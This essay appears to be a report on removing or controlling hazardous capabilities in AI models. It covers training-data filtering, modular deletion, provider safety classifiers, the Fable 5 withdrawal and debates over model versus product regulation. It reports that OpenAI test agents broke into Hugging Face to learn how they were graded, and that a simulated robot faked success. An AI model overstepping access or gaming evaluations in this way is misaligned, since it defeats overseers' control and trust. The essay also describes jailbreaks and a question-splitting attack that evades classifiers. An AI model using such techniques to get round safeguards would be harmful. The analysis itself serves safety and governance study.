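In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and did little harm to general performance. Restoring the deleted knowledge was about as hard as after filtering, and much harder than after unlearning. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models.

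GRAM also isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did when the researchers removed the labels from half the training text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tests a related method, offers an explanation. Once part of a model has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that part, which reinforces the separation.

This is the most attractive method for inherited hazards because a furniture shop could buy a model without the virology module and have no virology knowledge to guard. But no shop can do so yet. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, which is quite different from measuring what it could help someone do. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure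 it ever will.

Removing a module had a greater effect in larger models when the researchers measured that effect in training computation. Even so, the larger models were still better at the deleted subject in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

### Why cyber skill is harder to remove

All these methods need a boundary between what the model should lose and what it should keep. Much hazardous biology consists of specialised facts from a limited scientific literature. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for them, while other researchers who filtered out toxic text got mixed results. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, but a model can produce toxic text without any specialised knowledge.

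Finding flaws in software depends much more on general skill. A model has to read a program, work out what it does and notice where that differs from what its author intended. It learns these skills from ordinary code, including millions of programs unrelated to security. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) excludes such general capabilities from its definition of unlearning, because they arise from many different training examples and there may be no natural subset to delete.

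One of GRAM's simpler tests illustrates how hard it is to remove a capability by leaving a topic out of the training data. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out certain topics. A model that had never seen a story about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as a model trained on all the stories did 65% of the way through its training, because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories. Similarly, a model that had never read a text about hacking would probably learn a good deal about it from other programs.

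Removing programming altogether is easier. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an unlearning method that reduced a model's score on a set of programming problems to zero. It also cites earlier evidence that programming and mathematics use overlapping neurons, so the researchers had to train the model to keep its mathematical ability. A furniture shop could use a model that can't program, but the coding assistant needs one that can, and providers earn a lot of money from products like it.

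The tests overstate how well removal works for cyber capabilities. WMDP's cybersecurity questions cover concepts and passages from public code, and GRAM's cybersecurity data consisted of research papers. A low score on either would show that a model had lost facts about security. To find out whether it had lost the ability to hack, researchers would need to have it attack a test network like AISI's. There seems to be no published case of a model that failed such a test after removal and still programmed well. Anthropic accepts that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

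Biology may move in the same direction. As models get better at interpreting experiments and planning research, more of their usefulness to a biologist will come from general reasoning, which a word list can't catch.

### Models with public weights

When a provider publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers without the provider's classifiers and account controls. The only safeguards left are those built into the weights. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the filtering experiment, argues that suppression is a plausible safeguard only when users reach a model through services that its developer monitors.

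Suppose the shop runs an open-weight model on its own server. Its customers can type messages but can't change the weights, so refusal training still offers some protection, and the shop can add its own filters. But someone who wants dangerous help has no reason to use the shop. They can download the same model and alter it as they like, without the shop's filters. The provider can't recall downloaded copies, so a better filter in the next version doesn't make those copies safer.

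This makes removal much more important for open-weight models, and Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data their strongest available defence. But it only makes attacks harder, not impossible. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much training text, and think assembling good material may be the harder part for an attacker. As a rough indication, they note that creating the harmless WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making misuse more difficult and expensive is worthwhile even when it won't stop everyone, because most people who might misuse a model have limited money and skill.

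O'Brien, though lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, says in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will stop working as models become more capable. A robust solution would have to stop a model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when someone supplies it, and O'Brien thinks progress on this depends on new science rather than on scaling up known techniques.

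## What can the model's provider do that a product maker cannot?

A provider that can't remove a dangerous capability can still control access to it. Every question to the furniture shop's assistant and every answer it gives go through the provider's computers. The provider can check both for every product built on the model, including products whose makers added no safeguards. This doesn't help with models whose weights anyone can download.

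### How Claude Fable 5 handles dangerous requests

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and at first only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic gave it the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

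Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, and it searches past traffic for patterns of misuse. It also runs *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers during a conversation and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's own apps send blocked requests to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. That model can still answer harmless questions, and someone with a dangerous question gets no more help than it can give. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this switch to a weaker model happens in under 5% of sessions.

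For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories. The middle two are *dual-use*, meaning that they are useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Test break-ins, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
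| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The boundary between the two dual-use categories depends on uplift. Anthropic is willing to let Fable 5 find a flaw that rival models would find anyway, because defenders gain more from the discovery than attackers do. So as rival models improve, more flaws should move into the lower-risk category.

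These rules would hardly affect the furniture shop, but they would affect the coding assistant much more. If its maker built it on Fable 5, the assistant could debug programs and repair known flaws, but it would refuse to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, even for the program's owner.

### The safety margin

No classifier can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones perfectly. Suppose one gives each request a score from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it looks. If the provider blocks everything above 0.5, a dangerous request that scores 0.4 gets through. Lowering the limit to 0.2 blocks that request, but also many harmless ones that score between 0.2 and 0.5.

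Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the *safety margin*, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers often reaches only material that Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

In biology, the margin covered almost all questions when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked them because its tests suggested the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Good and bad uses of biology are hard to tell apart. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

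Blocking nearly everything let Anthropic release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than it could have with a more precise classifier. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could then explain laboratory results and help doctors with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

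### Why Anthropic withdrew the model

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team took the matter to the White House, whose AI adviser, David Sacks, said he hoped the model would return to general release once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

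Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

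This is mostly Anthropic's account, and the company has an interest in making the bypass look minor. But its comparison with weaker models is easier to trust because Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

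Every product built on Fable 5 lost its model for nearly three weeks. Even a furniture shop's assistant would have gone offline because of a dispute about software flaws, unless the shop had another model ready.

### Do the safeguards reach other companies' products?

Fable 5's classifiers also check requests from products that other companies build, but these products don't get the automatic switch to a weaker model by default. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the maker's code receives a refusal and has to handle it. If the shop's programmer hasn't planned for this, a customer who triggers a false alarm may see an error message. If the code instead resends the question to another company's model, only that model's safeguards apply.

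Product makers can also get Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to *Fable 5, why retention is the new normal*, Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic on these platforms for 30 days so that it can look for attacks that show up only across many requests.

A provider's control over the model also allows it to change a product's answers without telling the maker. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately weakened the model's help with some requests about developing leading AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that users were not told. Without notice, a product maker could hardly have distinguished a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company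 apologised after an outcry and promised to make the restriction visible.

Some provider safeguards use information that a product maker never receives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the internal activity of two of its models as they write. If the activity suggests a harmful passage is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. OpenAI also scans every conversation with a fast classifier that detects biology and cybersecurity content, and passes flagged content to a slower model that reasons about the danger. On deliberately difficult test cases, the whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology content and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber content. A product maker using a closed model could run its own classifiers, but only on the finished text.

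### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how much one jailbreak mattered, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a cyber jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, give the same help | Even experts work significantly faster |
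| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique reveals a critical, unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the provider can't fix the problem soon.

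Amazon's finding would probably get level 0, because weaker models could do the same things. That matches Anthropic's argument in June, but Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute, which is a reason for caution. Its partners include competitors and the company that reported the jailbreak, so they may correct any bias. OpenAI has also said it is working with industry partners on a common rating.

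The scale does not count how many products a jailbreak works in, which seems reasonable for measuring danger because an attacker needs only one. A shop that learns of a new jailbreak would still have to test whether it works in its own assistant.

### Harm spread over many requests

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss a plan spread over several. OpenAI warns that a user can take individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools and combine them into something harmful. A furniture shop would see only the steps that passed through its own assistant.

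*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. Before exploding a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the attacker asked ChatGPT several separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but never asked directly how to build a bomb.

The researchers built a benchmark to measure how much this kind of misuse helps an attacker and whether a provider can detect it. They define uplift as

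Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

Here *r*_attack(*T*) is the share of a set of harmful tasks *T* that an attacker completes with help from a strong, safeguarded model, and *r*_weak(*T*) is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone. If the weak model can already do the tasks, the strong one adds little.

The tasks therefore had to be difficult. A model generated 4,800 dangerous multiple-choice questions from the harmless ones in WMDP. The researchers kept a question only if several capable models gave the same answer, safety-trained models refused to answer it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Only 50 biology questions met all three conditions, along with some on cybersecurity.

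GPT-5 gave correct answers 1.3% of the time when asked the biology questions directly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. Breaking each question into harmless-looking parts and having a weak model combine the answers raised it to 50.6%. The test had only fifty multiple-choice questions, and answering them correctly is far from building a working weapon, but the result suggests that a model can refuse nearly every dangerous question and still provide much of the information needed to answer them.

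Brown and colleagues then tested detectors by their *AUC*, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. An existing safety classifier reached 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the divided questions. Training it on examples of both raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

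A *stateful* defence judges a user's history as well as the latest request. The researchers' version kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and gave them to a model to judge together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained classifier, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger model, which was better at detecting patterns across requests. False alarms still increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's traffic.

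### Recognising one customer among thousands

The stateful defence assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to that person, which is difficult when the requests come through someone else's product. Thousands of customers may use the shop's assistant, but all their questions reach the provider through the shop's account. A dangerous customer's questions would look like a small fraction of the requests from one very busy, mostly harmless user. Brown and colleagues' detectors did worst in this condition.

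OpenAI therefore lets product makers attach a *safety identifier* to each request, a label that distinguishes one end user from another. If a customer of the shop keeps asking for dangerous help, OpenAI can act against that customer without affecting the shop's other customers. It can monitor a suspicious account or user more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict access to the most sensitive capabilities or impose a ban. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra refuse most of the dual-use cyber requests it normally allows.

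The identifier is optional, and its usefulness depends on how well the shop knows its customers. Many people ask about a sofa without logging in, so the shop may be able to label only a visit or a browser. The labels alone also don't show that a customer of the shop and a user of a bank's assistant are the same person. The provider would need other evidence for that, such as similar requests arriving close together. Only the provider is in a position to make such connections, but it won't always succeed.

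The provider's options also depend on how the product connects to the model. OpenAI runs a separate monitor for agents that go beyond their instructions. Some products send requests without a lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't combine those requests into one sequence or automatically pause the conversation.

### Verified access for defenders and biologists

The coding assistant's main problem was that a program's owner and an attacker may make the same request. A provider can partly solve this by checking who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified people and organisations more help with authorised security work, through a version of its service called Daybreak Blue. Individual members must also turn on stronger protection for their accounts.

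OpenAI measured how much of various kinds of security work GPT-6 Astra would complete with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue:

| Kind of work | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The provider still restricts what verified users can do. Even with Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests, many of which were outside the programme's purpose. The provider also continues monitoring, partly because someone could steal a verified user's account or use it for unapproved work.

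OpenAI has a similar programme for biology, which is open to organisations rather than individuals and considers the institution and its intended use. Anthropic gives approved Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, and its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology work.

These programmes let a provider keep strict safeguards for the public without denying vaccine researchers the help they need. They are less useful to a company that sells a coding assistant to anyone with a credit card. The provider can verify that company, but the check would be worthless if the company passed its extra access on to unverified customers.

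### What government testers have found

A *universal jailbreak* works for many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each. The AI Security Institute (AISI) works with providers to look for such jailbreaks, and by December 2025 it had found them in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For biological misuse, however, the expert time needed to find one grew about fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

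*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute (Davies, 2025), describes how the time a jailbreak took rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies attributes such gains to companies' work on safeguards, since more capable models were hardly more resistant than others. Protection was uneven. In one comparison, a biological jailbreak took 5 hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful content took 10 minutes. The UK government also noted that protection varied between companies.

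OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026 seems to contain the most recent detailed government test results. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they didn't appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

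Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that judges dangerous content, and they got immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. An outsider would probably need longer. These hours are therefore not directly comparable with Davies's figures, and they don't show whether cyber safeguards have become harder to break.

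OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks also suggests that fixes can work against known techniques. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks while the safeguards were running. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the same attack, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the attack. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the attack's success rate fell to zero. The change protected every product that used those safeguards without product makers having to do anything.

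There are signs of further progress since July. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although OpenAI itself found some that helped develop exploits. Without external safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This comparison favours GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI had designed the attacks to defeat earlier models.

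Provider safeguards have made dangerous help harder to get, especially in biology, but they don't reliably stop a skilled and patient attacker. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thought that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible.

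### What the safeguards cost

Stricter safeguards turn away more legitimate users. SecureBio tested this with requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also failed to answer 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

If dangerous requests are rare, most of the blocked requests will be harmless, as with the off-topic detectors. Suppose 1 in 10,000 biology requests is harmful. In a million requests, the safeguards would stop about 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 47,000 harmless ones, or more than 560 harmless requests for each harmful one. The ratio in real use depends on how closely everyday questions resemble those in the test. A mistaken refusal usually does far less harm than help with a weapon, and providers can reduce that harm further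 by offering a weaker model's answer, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their own apps.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A provider can't find a pattern across a month of requests if it deletes each one immediately, so Anthropic keeps Fable 5 requests for 30 days, even for customers whose agreements say it will store nothing. Forrester points out that safety monitoring may now make data visible to governments. A furniture shop may not mind, but a hospital or law firm might have to choose another model. Clifford suggests that providers can limit the intrusion by producing reports on general patterns of misuse, which staff can study without examining individuals' data. Such reports would be less useful for identifying a particular customer who is planning an attack.

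Providers also know little about the products they protect. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk cyber work differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The coding assistant's maker may know that a customer has proved ownership of a program, while the provider sees only a request to break into it. The maker could pass this on, but the provider would need a way to check it.

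The furniture shop, for its part, knows that its customers never need help with virology or exploits. A general classifier has to let many biology questions through so that students and doctors can get answers. If the provider let the shop declare which subjects its assistant needs, the provider could block all biology in that product without affecting researchers who use other products.

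## Who should deal with the hazard, the provider or the product maker?

A declaration of that kind would require both companies, because the shop knows which subjects its customers need and the provider can enforce the limit where customers can't reach it. Much of the public argument has instead been between people who want rules for models and people who want rules for applications.

Whether a safeguard belongs in the model and which company should supply it are separate questions. Providers run safety classifiers and account monitoring, for example, even though these work outside the model's weights. Third parties run some other useful defences, such as scanners that catch malicious email.

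### Misuse and missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful content is on the linked page, which isn't in the model's input, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

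They make a similar argument about biological weapons. In their view, the information is already easy to find, and the hard part is the laboratory work and everything that follows it. Someone working through those steps would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology. To be sure of never helping such a person, a model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering.

A smarter model would have the same problem, because it would still lack the necessary information. A product could supply more context, for example by letting the model read a customer's emails to judge their intentions, but then a jailbreak could expose the emails too.

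The exceptions are AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Narayanan and Kapoor originally included sexual images made without consent, but withdrew them when a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in the image agreed. They added that a developer may still sensibly block all nude images, because this inconveniences users far less than blocking all emails.

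By the same reasoning, the furniture shop can block all biology questions. Refusing every question about bioengineering would make a general model much less useful to biologists, but they don't rely on the shop's assistant for their work. This context, which the model lacks, supports a much broader rule for the product than for the model as a whole. The rule is hard to enforce, though, because most of the models that Lei and colleagues tested often answered off-topic questions after a change of wording.

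The argument about context holds almost completely for the coding assistant, since owners and attackers may send it the same request.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations. Most defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Decisions about releasing a model should depend on its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing models and other tools. Because people can misuse any model, testers should look for early warnings of what attackers will soon be able to do instead of asking whether misuse is possible. Outsiders should lead this work, because a company that shows its own model can run a hacking campaign may be unable to fix the problem, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

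None of this gives the furniture shop much to do. An email scanner may protect the victims of someone who misused the shop's assistant, but it doesn't stop the misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They think misuse is much easier to recognise afterwards than to prevent request by request, because an analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account and may have evidence from an actual attack. For most products, the host is the provider or a cloud company. But if the shop ran an open-weight model on its own server, it would be the host and would have to meet these standards itself, including watching for people planning attacks.

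One can accept nearly all of this and still reject the claim in the essay's title. Some measures work best in the model, others in the product or in society at large, and a general rule against acting in any of these places would exclude good measures. The main reason to act on the model, described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, is that a measure taken at training or release can reduce the risk of many later uses. For instance, a developer can leave virology out of a model's training data without having to assess any user's intentions. Other measures, such as checking that a customer owns a program, require information from outside the model.

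Siddiqui and colleagues likewise recommend combining controls on the training data, the weights and the system around the model, because each fails in a different way when used alone.

### Motors and blenders

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wants governments to regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he compares a model to an electric motor. The same motor design can go into a blender, a car or a weapon, and engineers can assess the risks only once they know which. Ng accepts that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but thinks horsepower is a poor measure of risk because either motor could drive machinery in a laboratory making a biological weapon.

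Ng used the comparison again in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter opposing the Californian bill SB 1047. The bill could have made a developer liable if someone used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. Ng argued that under such a law, motor makers would close down or make only tiny motors, and society would lose dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *Keep Open Source Free*, Ng praised the European Union's AI Act for its rules on applications such as software that sorts job applications, but objected to its reporting duties for developers of general-purpose models.

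The motor comparison works well for hazards that depend on the application, but not for inherited ones. Putting a motor in a blender limits what the motor can do, whereas a customer may still be able to get virology out of a model that has been put in a sofa assistant. Ng points out in the letter that jailbreaks work even on closed models whose developers have trained them carefully. Ng takes this as a reason not to hold developers liable, but it is also a reason to doubt that regulators can judge an application's safety without looking at its model.

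Ng's test for which applications need the strictest rules has a similar problem. The Senate statement proposes heavier duties for applications with more users, since a chat service with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100. For an inherited hazard, the worst case depends little on the number of users. One person can get the same dangerous answer from a small shop's assistant as from a famous product, and would probably prefer whichever is less closely watched. If regulators counted the users of every product built on a model, Ng's test would put the heaviest duties on the provider.

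### How Ng would estimate the risk

Ng also recommends estimating catastrophic risks by listing the steps that would have to occur, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Getting advice on a biological weapon is only one step. Ng compares it to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal, which is still very hard to do even if the advice is good.

This is a sensible method, but it can make partial help look less important than it is. Suppose a project has three difficult steps, each with a 10% chance of success:

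0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If a model raises the chance to 20% at each step, the result is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

The chance of completing the project is still below 1%, but it is eight times as high. These numbers are invented, and a model may give little help with physical work. But the example shows that evaluators can't dismiss the risk just because the other steps are hard. They also need to know how many of those steps the model makes easier.

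Ng expected defenders to benefit when AI makes security flaws easier to find, because defenders can then repair the flaws, unless the attacker has much better AI than the victim, as when a state attacks a regional bank. The argument covers finding flaws but not exploiting them, and Ng made it before models could take over whole test networks on their own.

### Why product rules may come too late

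The opposite criticism is that product rules leave too much out. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a common kind of proposal in which a company builds an AI system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa thinks this can't be relied on for advanced AI, because testers can't yet reliably judge how a system will behave after release, and the system may do serious harm while its developers are still building or testing it.

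Korzekwa's examples concern AI that misbehaves by itself. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to succeed. In another experiment, simulated organisms evolved to recognise when a researcher was testing them and to stop reproducing during the test.

Misuse is just as hard to test for, though for a different reason. The shop's assistant can pass tests made up of ordinary customers' questions without hiding anything.

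Harm during development is a problem for the provider but not for the shop, since an unfinished sofa assistant endangers nobody. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a test gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Rules about finished products would not have applied, because no product existed yet.

Korzekwa thinks product rules could still be part of a good system, especially early on. That seems right for inherited hazards. Product rules can make a product maker protect its API key and test its tools, but they can't make it find out which hazardous capabilities the underlying model has.

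### How the positions have moved

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, revise some of their earlier views after the break-in at Hugging Face. They say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, which was Korzekwa's point three years earlier. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in cybersecurity. In 2024 they thought open models posed little marginal risk in finding software flaws. They now call cyberattacks an urgent risk and think companies should be liable for what their agents do.

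The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that limits on who can use the best models gain a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. Instead of relying on the model, it favors *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get help finding their own flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully.

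AISI's finding that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks supports their estimate. A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them, as Project Glasswing's partners were meant to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run. Screening DNA orders works wherever the customer got the advice, unlike any measure by a provider or product maker. But it doesn't protect against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which require no laboratory supplies.

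By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favoured a broad portfolio of defences, with work on the model's own behaviour as only one part (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). That is close to what their critics wanted in 2024. Ng seems to have changed his position less. In September, he described warnings of human extinction as a publicity campaign meant to shape regulation, according to Constantin (*Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026). But a person can think extinction impossible and still worry about a chatbot that helps someone attack a hospital's computers.

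### A safety case in modules

If both companies have work to do, someone has to combine it. Safety engineers already have a tool for this, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and the railways and the offshore oil industry followed after disasters of their own.

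McDermid and colleagues and Habli and colleagues, two overlapping groups, propose a safety case for AI made of separate modules:

- The *AI ethics argument* weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, and justifies the trade-offs to the people they affect.
- The *system safety argument* covers the whole product in its setting, including its hazards, monitors and human oversight.
- The *purpose-specific model argument* covers a model that developers have trained and tested for one job. If a product uses retrieval to adapt a general model to its purpose, the argument that this is safe belongs here too.
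- The *general-purpose model argument* covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, with evidence from capability tests, outside audits and attempted attacks.

The provider is best placed to write the general-purpose model argument, and the product maker has to write the system safety argument. The product maker can then support its argument with the provider's conclusions, without repeating tests that it has no means to run.

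A provider could support its module by arguing that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards prevent the harm (a *control* argument), or that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended (a *trustworthiness* argument). It could also rely on another AI system's judgement that the model is safe, an approach called *deference*, but McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of this because the two systems may share the same weaknesses.

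### The two assistants

Neither group works through a chatbot. Applied to the two assistants, the division might look like this:

| | Furniture shop's assistant | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **What the provider must claim** | The model lacks the dangerous ability, or the service blocks a stated share of dangerous requests under stated conditions | The same for biology. For cyber, how much help unverified and verified users can get |
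| **What the maker may assume** | The claim holds while the shop meets the conditions | The claim holds for the level of access the maker has |
| **What the maker must still show** | It meets the conditions, its instructions don't weaken refusals, and no feature avoids the safeguards | The same, plus who its users are and which machines its programs can reach |
| **What remains** | Jailbreaks that defeat the provider's safeguards | Those jailbreaks, and permitted help that attackers can use |

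An inability claim would be the most useful to the shop, because it would hold whatever the shop did with its wrapper. For a leading model in late 2026, the provider would more likely make a control claim. That claim might include detection rates like those OpenAI published for GPT-5.6. Such rates are useful only if the provider also describes the test and the conditions under which they apply.

The shop's work begins with meeting the conditions on the provider's claim. It might have to keep its API key secret, label each customer's requests and leave the model's weights unchanged. It would also have to make sure that its code never passes a refused question to another company's model, because the provider's claim doesn't cover that model.

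The shop must then show that it hasn't made the model worse, for example by comparing its assistant with the unmodified model, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with custom GPTs.

For the coding assistant, the provider can't claim that the model lacks hazardous cybersecurity capabilities, and the product maker wouldn't want a model that lacked them. The provider's claim would instead be about what the model does under each type of access, as in OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra with and without Daybreak Blue, the version for verified defenders. If the maker has standard access, it may assume that its customers will rarely get a working exploit. With verified access, it must show that only people covered by the programme can use that access.

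Even then, the assistant will sometimes find a flaw for someone who means to exploit it. No technical part of the case removes this risk, so the maker has to justify it in the ethics argument by showing that the benefit to people repairing their programs outweighs the help that attackers get. The shop can't make this argument, because nobody buying a sofa benefits from an assistant that knows about pathogens.

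### Counting near misses

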